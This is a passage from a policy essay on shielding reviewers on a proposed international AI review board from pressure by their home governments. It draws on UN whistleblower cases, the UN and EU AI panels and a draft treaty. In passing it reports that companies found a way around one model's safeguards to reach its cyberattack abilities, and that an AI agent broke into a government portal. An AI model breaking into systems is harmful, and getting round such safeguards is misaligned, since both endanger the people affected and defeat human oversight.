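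However, UN managers or the Secretary-General would have to carry out all the remedies, and they can return a staff member to her UN job but cannot order a ministry to give back her passport. The United Nations (2017) rules on misconduct describe investigations as administrative inquiries into whether a staff member behaved badly, so a diplomat has no obligation to answer investigators' questions. The rule that makes the administration prove its innocence does not apply to a foreign government either.

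The policy does not cover experts on mission, so none of the nine review board members would be covered unless the body also gave them consultants' contracts. A UN manager who punishes an outside person for reporting misconduct may face discipline, but that person cannot use the procedure described above.

The 1982 UN instruction on arrests, ST/AI/299, deals directly with harm by governments. Officials must tell headquarters of an arrest immediately, whether or not it seems connected with official work, and the UN can then help arrange a lawyer. But the instruction covers only arrest and detention, so a reviewer could not use it to report that a brother had lost his job.

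The Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service, which most UN organisations apply, repeat the ban on government instructions, even for seconded staff, and the duty to report breaches of the organisation's rules. An article in UN Today, a magazine for international officials, notes that the Standards also mention the matching duty of member states, but they offer no remedy if a state breaches it. A review of the Standards, still under way in 2025, covers seconded staff and dealings with member states, so it would be a natural place to add a duty to report pressure and a person to receive the reports.

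### How many people the rules have protected

Cronin and Afifi, inspectors at the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN organisations, counted 278 formal complaints of retaliation at 18 organisations between 2012 and 2016 (*Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations*, 2018). Ethics offices found a prima facie case in 62 of them, and investigators confirmed retaliation in 20. The whole UN system employed more than 150,000 people.

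The inspectors also surveyed staff. About 13 per cent of those who said they had reported misconduct or taken part in an inquiry in the previous five years said they had faced retaliation for it. Only 40 per cent of this group had reported the retaliation, and few of them had gone to an ethics office. Many staff who kept quiet about misconduct thought nothing would be done if they reported it.

The UN Secretariat's figures since then show more people coming forward. The table uses the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026).

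| Year | Enquiries about retaliation | First reviews completed | Prima facie cases | Retaliation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 128 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 139 | 45 | 11 | 1 |
| 2023 | 184 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 219 | 55 | 12 | 4 |
| 2025 | 284 | 49 | 10 | 5 |

Over the five years, the office completed 223 first reviews, found a prima facie case in 39 and confirmed retaliation 14 times. Some of these findings relate to complaints from earlier years. Many of the complaints may be ordinary workplace disputes, so the low success rate does not prove that the office rejects good ones. However, in 2025 the chair of the UN's Ethics Panel, which brings together the heads of several ethics offices, reviewed ten decisions by offices outside the Secretariat and overturned four.

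These figures do not measure how often governments were behind the harm. Someone whose home government was punishing her would have had little reason to apply, since the office could not order that government to stop.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

Emma Reilly, a human rights lawyer, joined the UN human rights office in Geneva in 2012. The following February she objected to the office's practice of telling Chinese diplomats, at their government's request, which activists were coming to sessions of the UN Human Rights Council. She was not under pressure from her own government.

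TRT World's *UN passed dissidents' info to China, says a UN employee* describes emails that Reilly gave to the Anadolu Agency. In September 2012 a Chinese diplomat sent the office a list of people and asked, as a "usual practice", whether any of them had requested accreditation. An official replied with two names. One was Dolkun Isa, the Uyghur campaigner whom UN security officers removed from a forum in New York in 2017. Reilly says that Chinese agents visited Isa's family home to make him stop campaigning, and that his brother was arrested. In *Complicit in Genocide* (2026), published by UN Watch, an advocacy group that supports her, she says more than 50 people were named.

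The office has not denied confirming names. In 2017 it stated that China and other governments regularly asked about delegates, and that it answered only once accreditation was formally under way and it was sure there was no obvious security risk. It says the practice ended in 2015, while Reilly says it continued. They also disagree about how dangerous the practice was, and here Reilly has the stronger case. An official in Geneva could hardly be sure what Chinese police would do to a delegate's relatives, and a government that already had a list of suspects learned something useful from a confirmation.

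The dispute about how the UN treated Reilly is separate. In February 2017 a news site published a confidential Ethics Office memo about her allegations, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1546* (2025). The Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General* (2021) complains that the UN had never credibly investigated her reports, had removed her protected status and was threatening to dismiss her. The UN dismissed her in November 2021, saying she had communicated with outsiders without permission. She says she was dismissed for speaking up.

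The tribunals have mostly sided with the UN. In June 2025 the UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed Reilly's appeal about protection against retaliation in *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025). According to a summary by the United Nations (2025), the issues included whether there was an administrative decision she could challenge. The tribunal also dismissed her appeal in a harassment case arising from a separate report about recruitment. These two judgments concerned her rights as an employee and did not settle whether the office had put activists in danger.

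An AI reviewer could be in a similar position if she found that colleagues were telling a ministry how board members intended to vote. Her complaint would count as a report of misconduct, and the retaliation policy would apply if she was on the staff. But if managers considered the practice normal and she went to the press, she would risk dismissal under the rules on outside contacts. Reviewers should therefore be able to take such complaints to someone outside the management who can order the practice to stop while investigating it.

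### The Douma inspectors

Inspectors alleged that a government had pressed them directly in the dispute over the Syrian town of Douma, where an attack on 7 April 2018 killed more than 40 people. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had reached the site. A finding of no chemical attack would have embarrassed three of the organisation's most powerful members. Its fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

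Two inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had reached this result. Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist who worked on the interim report, complained internally in June 2018 that a redraft made the evidence for chlorine look stronger than it was. Ian Henderson, a South African engineer, concluded that two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which suggested that the attack had been staged. His assessment leaked in May 2019, and internal emails and other documents leaked later that year.

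The British journalist Jonathan Steele, relying on one of the inspectors, reported in November 2019 that a senior official had invited members of the drafting team to his office in July 2018. Three American officials were waiting and told them emphatically that the Syrian government had carried out a gas attack. The inspectors thought this was unacceptable pressure. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from influencing inspectors but does not stop them from providing information.

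The organisation set up an inquiry that covered only the release of confidential information and reported in February 2020. It found that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. It also found that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had played only a minor supporting role, and that Whelan had left before most of the mission's work took place. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that they were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters reply that Henderson inspected the cylinders in Douma himself and that management kept dissenting work out of the final report.

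Later evidence supports the organisation on the chemistry and engineering. In January 2023 a separate team, set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had also considered whether the attack was staged. But its conclusion has no bearing on whether the American officials held the meeting or whether it was proper, and an inquiry into leaks could not settle that either. The organisation would have served itself better by publishing a list of its mission's contacts with governments. Russia had also tried to persuade the organisation, but openly, by bringing Syrian witnesses to its headquarters in April 2018.

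Whelan and Henderson also faced the problem that scientific disagreement is usually not misconduct. Cronin and Afifi point out that rules against retaliation can do very little for staff who criticise a policy or procedure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Nearly a quarter of the individual cases they studied began as this kind of dissent. All of these staff suffered severe retaliation, and half of the cases ended in resignation and a lawsuit.

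AI reviewers will often disagree about the evidence, because the tests they rely on will be new. An engineer who thinks a safety test is badly designed should be able to attach her written objection to the decision, and the board should have to answer it. Any meeting with a government about a pending request should be on the record and include at least two reviewers, and the board should offer other member states the same opportunity to meet. An official who arranged a private briefing would then be breaking a clear rule, and a reviewer could report it as misconduct.

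### What protection from a home state would need

A reviewer who reports pressure from her own government needs several protections that the UN policy does not provide. They have to be in place before she reports, because afterwards her government can cancel her passport or freeze her bank account.

A reviewer under pressure needs to report to someone whom neither her government nor the head of the organisation can dismiss, such as a retired judge appointed by the governing body for a single term. The judge should record the report on the day she makes it and tell the board only what it needs to know. The process could borrow the UN's rule on the burden of proof. If a laboratory abolished her post soon after she reported pressure, her government would have to show that the post would have been abolished anyway. If the government refused to answer, the judge would find against it. The judge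 could not force the government to reverse the decision, but the finding could trigger payments to her and penalties set out in the treaty.

A reviewer who reports pressure from her government needs the right to stay in another country after her term ends, even if her passport is no longer valid. An ordinary visa for international officials expires with the job, when she would need it most. The host country would also have to promise not to extradite her for anything she did in her official role. She should have a choice of several countries, since the one where the board sits may be a close ally of her government.

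People can remain in danger after moving abroad. Sakshi Post's *China targetting Hong Kong Democracy Council over involvement with UN* reports on two senior employees of a Washington group who had dealt with the UN. The Hong Kong authorities declared them fugitives and offered about $130,000 for information leading to the arrest of each. One of them, Carmen Lau, said police had questioned relatives in Hong Kong, and that neighbours in London had received letters giving her address and encouraging them to collect the bounty.

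**Family relocation.** Her partner and children need the right to live and work in the same country, and the organisation should offer to move them when she is appointed. Parents, brothers and sisters are harder to protect, because they may not want to leave and her government may refuse to let them go. If they stay, the organisation can mainly offer publicity. The Secretary-General already publishes a yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN (humanrightsdefenders.blog, *UN Secretary-General's 2025 report highlights reprisals against human rights defenders*, 2025). An AI review body could publish a similar report about its members' families, but relatives should be able to opt out, since publicity may make their situation worse.

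A protected pension and an income after the term would help any reviewer, but they matter even more for one who reports pressure. The income should last until she finds comparable work. Member states should pay the money into a fund when the board starts work. Otherwise a government could punish its national and then withhold its share of her compensation. Five years' pay at $250,000 a year for all nine members would cost $11.25 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run.

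These protections could attract false claims, for instance from a reviewer who wanted to live abroad. The judge could grant the right of residence without deciding whether the claim was true, and require evidence only for the payments and penalties. Other governments could still win her favour by offering her family a home before their own companies applied for exemptions, so she should not vote on requests from the country where she has settled.

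### The reviewer on leave from a national laboratory

A board member might oppose her own country's request while her laboratory is keeping her post open. A week before the vote, the laboratory's director could telephone her, putting nothing in writing, to say that the country needs this training run and that he may not be able to hold her post much longer.

Under rules like the UN's, the reviewer could tell the head of the organisation, who could send a protest. The government would reply that the laboratory was reorganising. She could not use the policy against retaliation because she is not on the staff, and even a staff member could not use it to get a laboratory post back. The 1982 instruction would not apply because nobody has arrested her, and functional immunity does not cover the loss of a job. If she kept quiet and voted for the request, it would pass by five votes to four.

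With the four protections in place, she would report the call to the judge the same day. The board would postpone the vote because the pressure came from the applicant's state. If the laboratory dropped her, the fund would pay her, and her husband and children could stay with her abroad. She could then vote against the request even if she expected to lose everything she had at home.

She would still lose a great deal. She took leave because she wanted to go back, and the laboratory may be the only place in her country where she can do the work she trained for. The fund can replace her salary, but not her colleagues or her security clearance. Many people in her position would probably keep quiet about the call and find a reason to abstain. Like a resignation, an abstention would leave the request one vote short, so the government would gain nothing from that vote. But it would learn that she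 gives way, and it might ask for more the next time it called.

The protections would fail if the director made a veiled threat against the reviewer's parents instead of her job. The organisation could reduce this risk by choosing reviewers whose close relatives already live abroad or are willing to move. But that would exclude most candidates from the countries where families are in the greatest danger, and those countries' governments would have a good argument for rejecting the board's decisions.

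## Independence rules in existing and proposed AI review bodies

Two groups of outside experts already assess AI for international organisations, one for the UN and one for the EU, but neither can allow or forbid a training run. Governments agreed the rules for both quite recently, so the rules are a fair guide to how much protection states will give AI experts while little is at stake. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give its reviewers real power over training runs, but it contains almost nothing about their independence.

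### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve "in their personal capacity" for three years and publish a yearly report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must not prescribe policy, and the panel cannot deal with military AI. The panel could describe the dangers of large training runs, but it could hardly rule on a particular exemption request.

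AP (2026) reported that the Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. He had to give due consideration to government nominees and could not choose more than two people with the same nationality or employer. That cap is worth copying because it limits how many members any one home government can pressure. The resolution excludes UN employees but not people who work for governments.

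The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026, for terms that end on 11 February 2029. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, said that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

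Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, saying he managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as Sberbank's managing director for "Human-Centric AI", which means he runs a programme rather than the whole bank. But the Russian state controls Sberbank, and he also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, so his government could put pressure on him through his work.

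Other members also have government ties. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each post gives a government the kind of leverage over the member that the laboratory has over the board member on leave, though neither post is evidence of bias.

The US government voted against the panel's membership, which includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Six members of other nationalities, including one whom the UN lists under Iran, also hold posts at US universities, so the United States is a host government for them. If it refused them visas or cancelled their research grants, it would not breach the resolution.

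### Disclosure instead of an oath

Every candidate for the UN panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. Candidates also had to commit to taking a substantial part in the work "while ensuring scientific independence and integrity", which is the closest the resolution comes to an oath. Member states make no promise in return, and the resolution does not mention instructions from governments. It also does not name anyone to check the disclosures, provide for removing a member or deal with immunity.

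Members of the United Nations AI panel are probably experts on mission. The resolution does not use the term, but the General Assembly created the panel "within the United Nations" and appoints its members, which fits the International Court's broad reading of "mission" in Mazilu's case. If so, they have an expert's immunities, even in their own countries, and should have signed the declaration for experts, which includes a promise to take no instructions. The United Nations' public account of how the panel stays independent mentions only disclosure and service in a personal capacity. The Assembly could settle the members' status in one sentence, preferably before any government arrests a member.

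In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, attributes the panel's thin independence rules to the negotiations. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. The two sides agreed more easily on keeping out the influence of big technology companies, although four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel's officers to write them.

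Richer countries did get one strong protection, because the AI panel's resolution has no step where governments approve the panel's findings line by line, as they do with the main summary of the UN's climate panel. The Assembly can only hear from the AI panel's chairs and give its views, up to twice a year, and the UN says its own officials do not review or approve the findings. A government that dislikes a draft therefore has no official way to change it, which makes private pressure on the members more tempting.

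### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

In July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that neither the panel's preliminary report nor its founding documents explained how the panel would stay independent of companies or states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

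The report named its funders, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions. It included no declarations of members' interests. It also presented a broad consensus, with a note that no member endorsed every point, instead of showing where members disagreed. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations and its members' disagreements. They also asked governments and the UN for:

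- public declarations of interests, and a standing committee with rules for excluding members who have a conflict
- pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work
- a clear separation between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy goals.

The UN's account of the panel partly meets the last point by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. It does not meet the request for public declarations, which would help protect against pressure from home governments as well as companies, because readers could see who is on leave from a ministry or a national laboratory.

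Publishing the deliberations could expose members who contradicted their governments, the problem Dunoff and Pollack describe in their trilemma. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing dissenting arguments without names.

Governments can also press the panel as a whole. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide in a 2027 review whether to continue the panel, well before the members' terms end. Governments are more divided than they were. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia had proposed the draft, which concerned support for the panel and for the yearly meeting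 that receives its report. Some opponents may have objected to the sponsor or the wording, since European governments had backed the panel in February.

### What the EU asks of its experts

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk" and needs extra safeguards, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission decides, and the panel may advise it. This is probably the closest thing in current law to an exemption request, though the developer is trying to avoid extra duties rather than a ban.

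The experts must be independent of every AI provider, a rule that would exclude the four UN panel members who work for American technology companies. In their work for their own panel, the experts must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". This is clearer than the Charter's wording because it covers companies and the Commission as well as governments. Each expert must also publicly declare their interests, as Tucker and colleagues want UN panel members to do.

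Under Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. A home government therefore cannot drop an expert by declining to nominate her again. But to serve a second term, she needs the approval of the Commission, whose decisions she advises on. The Commission can also replace an expert who no longer meets the conditions, as it can in its other expert groups.

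Article 68 of the EU AI Act puts duties only on the scientific panel's experts, much as the League of Nations' declaration of 1932 bound only its officials. It does not require member states to respect the experts' independence, whereas the EU treaties oblige governments to respect the independence of commissioners and not to try to influence them. The Act also lets member states call on the experts for help with enforcement, for which the states may have to pay.

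EU law is clearer than UN law about officials' immunity in their own countries. A protocol to the EU treaties protects EU officials from legal proceedings in every member state over their official acts, "whatever their nationality". That wording would have ruled out Romania's argument in Mazilu's case. But the protocol covers officials and other servants of the EU. An outside expert on a panel is probably neither, so a developer could try to sue her in her own country over a warning she helped to write.

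An expert employed by a national laboratory may be better protected if she reports pressure. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive binds public and private employers, and Scher and colleagues note that it also covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. If the laboratory dismissed her after such a report, it would have to prove that it had other reasons.

A ministry that told an expert on the EU's scientific panel what to write would not clearly breach Article 68 of the AI Act, which only forbids the expert to take instructions. However, the EU Whistleblower Directive also covers reports of acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules, and pressuring an independent expert seems to fit, though the argument is untested. It would also fail in the cases that matter most, because the directive does not cover the disclosure of classified information and the AI Act does not apply to systems used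 only for military or national security purposes.

### Who answers to whom in the draft by Scher and colleagues

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China form an Executive Council that oversees a technical body. Other states may join the Council later. When a training run needs the American and Chinese inspectors' approval, the developer must also show the technical body all its training code and data and estimate the run's size. The body's staff may reject the run if they do not get enough access, and may order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. The inspectors check that the run uses only approved techniques. Further training of models that existed when the agreement began is capped at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP.

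Of the people who would handle these requests, only the Director-General and the technical staff would work for the body itself, so only they would need protection from their home governments. The inspectors would answer to Washington or Beijing, and each member state would send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict.

The Director-General, who can authorise runs above the limit subject to a veto, serves four years and may have a second term. The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them without giving a reason. It acts by consensus, so Washington apparently could not force a recall without Beijing's agreement, which is better protection than Bustani had. But either state could block a second term by withholding its consent, as the United States did with Jennifer Hillman. Council members also pay the whole regular budget, so staff salaries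 would depend on the two governments with most at stake.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no oath, no ban on staff taking outside instructions and no promise by states not to influence them. It gives no one immunity, not even inspectors. These omissions are surprising because the draft borrows heavily from treaties that contain such clauses. It even quotes a passage on industrial secrets from the paragraph of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute that forbids staff to take outside instructions.

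They offer the text as an example and leave many details to annexes, though the annexes they mention cover chips, equipment and monitoring, not staff. They also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the text, just as the atomic energy agency has its own statute. A statute for the technical body could supply the missing clauses.

The technical body would also find it hard to keep a reviewer's opinion secret, because it would have to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If a Chinese member of the technical staff wrote that a Chinese run was unsafe, her government could read her notes.

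### Would Article X cover a reviewer who reports pressure?

Article X of the draft would protect whistleblowers much better than the UN's policy against retaliation, because it binds governments as well as managers. They may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison a whistleblower, restrict her movements or cancel her visa. The same protection covers relatives and close associates put at risk by her report. Member states must offer her and her family asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe passage. No confidentiality agreement can stop her from making a protected report. The reviewer on leave from a national laboratory would need nearly all of these protections, but the draft does not guarantee her an income.

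Article X would cover her, since it applies to employees, public officials, researchers and anyone else with important information, but it might not cover her report. It covers credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations of the agreement, and about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Its examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations, but not pressure on a reviewer. No article forbids states to influence the staff, so pressure alone does not violate the agreement.

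She could still report some kinds of pressure, such as a ministry telling her to overlook unapproved code, which would be an attempt to evade verification. But if the ministry told her to support an honest request for a larger run, she would have no violation to report, because the run would be legal once the Director-General had authorised it. The laboratory director's telephone call in the earlier example was pressure of this second kind. She could argue that the run itself posed a risk of extinction, but her protection would then depend on the question the reviewers disagreed about.

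Adding a one-sentence promise by every state not to seek to influence reviewers, as in Article 100 of the UN Charter, would close most of this gap. Pressure would then violate the agreement, and Article X would apply without any other change.

American and Chinese reviewers would still be exposed. The Executive Council decides whether a state has violated the agreement, apparently by consensus, so each of the two governments could block a finding against itself. Article X requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, but also to pass everything it receives, which would include reports of pressure, to Washington and Beijing. The draft leaves open which rule prevails. Even with the reviewer's name removed, an account of a telephone call about one request would identify her to the caller. The independent judge who receives reports of pressure would therefore have to sit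 outside the technical body and be exempt from the duty to share information.

### Other AI treaties, and a comparison

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each member state to have a body that oversees compliance independently and impartially. But these are national bodies, so their members' protection from their own government depends largely on that government's law. At the international level, the treaty has only a conference of state representatives. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Chemical Weapons Convention are much better models for staff clauses than any of these AI texts.

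| Body | Oath or ban on instructions | Immunity | Term | Removal | Channel for reporting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No oath in the resolution, only a commitment to scientific independence; the declaration for experts on mission probably applies | Probably that of experts on mission, which holds at home | Three years; no rule on renewal | No rule in the resolution; the Assembly could probably end an appointment | None |
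| EU scientific panel | Ban on instructions from anyone; public declaration of interests | Probably none | Two years, renewable | By the Commission, if an expert no longer meets the conditions | None of its own; the EU's whistleblower rules may apply |
| Scher draft, Director-General | None | None | Four years, renewable once | By the Executive Council, without a stated reason | Article X, which does not clearly cover pressure |
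| Scher draft, technical staff | None | None | No rule | No rule | Article X, which does not clearly cover pressure |
| Scher draft, American and Chinese inspectors | None; they represent their governments | None | Up to their government | By their government | Article X, for violations of the agreement |

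## Would oaths and immunities hold for a strategically valuable training run?

A pessimist would say that these protections fail in the one case that matters, when a government badly wants a particular training run to go ahead. The argument has four premises:

1. The home government gains more from the ruling it wants than it loses if someone catches it pressing a reviewer.
2. It can press her in ways that immunity does not reach.
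3. The pressure stays hidden long enough for the run to finish.
4. Enough reviewers yield to change the result.

Together, the four premises imply that the board will approve a run it would otherwise have refused. Each is plausible, but the argument depends on all four, so an agreement could defeat it by making any one of them false.

### How governments treat frontier AI in late 2026

How far a government would go for a training run depends on how much it values frontier models, the most capable ones. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that these models have gone from ordinary commercial software to strategic national assets.

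The American government acted on that view on 12 June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, the commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

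Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the danger was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the software flaws found this way minor. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's stronger model.

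On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Only Fable 5 was therefore unavailable to everyone for the full 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Tucker and colleagues point out that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process.

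American officials have also begun reviewing models before release. An executive order of 2 June expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But later that month OpenAI, under government pressure, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In August the government reportedly finished a review framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an international board might be unable to examine an American model at all.

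In December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said he "was briefed on something" but could not give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026).

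Other governments also treat AI as a security matter. In November, Australia's foreign minister named it a key challenge, two months after the country learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics (UA.News, *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026).

In most of these American cases, the government was restraining its own companies, so a home government will not always side with its developers. But a government can stop a domestic run without an international board. It needs the board's vote to get a domestic run approved or a foreign one blocked, and those are the cases in which it would pressure a reviewer.

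### Is the ruling worth more than the cost of being caught?

A government can expect to gain from pressing a reviewer if d × G is greater than q × C. G is what the approved run is worth to the government, and d is how much the pressure raises the chance of approval. C is what the government loses if it is caught, and q is the chance of being caught.

Governments have faced few consequences for interfering with international officials. Turkey jailed Judge Akay despite a binding order, and the Security Council did nothing. The United States had José Bustani removed from the chemical weapons organisation and remained a leading member of it. The gain from interfering with an AI review would be unusually large if Scher and colleagues are right that the leading American and Chinese developers are only about six months apart.

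The best reply is that an AI agreement, unlike earlier cases, involves a rival that is watching closely and can retaliate. If China learned that Washington had rigged a ruling, it could stop obeying the limits itself. This threat works best on the governments most likely to press reviewers. A government that presses a reviewer wants both the run and the agreement, since otherwise it could start the run without permission, so it has a lot to lose.

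The rival's threat to leave is less credible than it sounds, though, because the rival wants to keep the agreement too. Leaving over one disputed approval would restart the race, and that prospect would not much deter a government that expects to win. Smaller, automatic penalties are more credible. The agreement could cancel any approval won by pressure and block the offending state's requests for the next two years.

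*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests another penalty, a ban on advanced chip imports for countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. This would hurt most countries badly, but not the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. China already faces American limits on buying them and has been building up its own suppliers. The first premise is therefore probably false for middle-sized states under a well-written agreement. For the two strongest states, whether it holds depends mainly on whether each would punish the other.

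### Levers that immunity does not reach

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, or describing it to them in conversation, counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A deliberate violation of the rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

The letter to Anthropic stretched the rules further by treating remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to grant the power to treat remote use as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

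Suppose the developer applying to the nine-member board is American. A similar letter would bar the seven foreign members from examining the model. Only the two American members could examine it, and they are the ones Washington can pressure. If they described restricted details to their colleagues, they might be committing a crime at home.

Immunity should cover that conversation because it is official work. But it does not cover the developer's employees, who would have to hand over the files against their lawyers' advice. An AI agreement should therefore require each state to exempt the board from its export controls before its companies can apply. American rules already include a similar exception for nuclear and chemical weapons inspections. The board should also refuse any request whose files it cannot see, so that withholding them does not help the applicant.

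Secrecy law raises a harder problem, because a government may honestly believe that a multinational board will leak. The *Financial Times* reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic rated at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Scher and colleagues accept that checking compliance with their agreement could expose sensitive information. Caroline Zier, who leads national security initiatives at OpenAI, wanted negotiators in any AI talks between Washington and Beijing to be "very aware of what information you are able to expect in return" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

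The encryption warning suggests how this could distort a ruling. If a proposed model might break widely used codes, a small team that works closely with an intelligence agency could have the best evidence. A reviewer who had once belonged to that team could not explain why she was worried, so her colleagues would have to vote without the most important fact about the run, even though nobody had threatened anyone.

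Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret any such work they know about. Under other articles, agencies can ask citizens for help, and the authorities can detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecute them in serious cases.

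Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds. The law also tells agencies to respect citizens' rights, and Chinese security services could put pressure on people long before 2017. The article's secrecy clause may matter more to a reviewer than its duty to help. If an agency asked a Chinese board member how her colleagues intended to vote, she would break her oath by answering, and she might break Chinese law by telling the board about the request.

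American law imposes no such general duty on citizens, but it gives the government similar powers over companies. The FBI can use a national security letter to obtain a person's telephone and bank records without a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the company to tell the customer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress authorizes for a few years at a time, has let agencies require communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Foreign reviewers in Vienna would be obvious targets. Americans with security clearances must also report many of their close contacts with foreigners, which for a reviewer could include fellow board members. The 1946 UN Convention protects an expert's own papers, but extending that protection to a telephone company's records of her calls would be difficult.

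Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. That makes training runs easier to find, but it also means that most people who can judge a very large run have worked for one of these companies or for a government laboratory. Earlier sections suggested barring former reviewers from joining a developer whose request they had judged. With so few employers, a reviewer who spent several years on the board could be barred from almost every job they were trained for.

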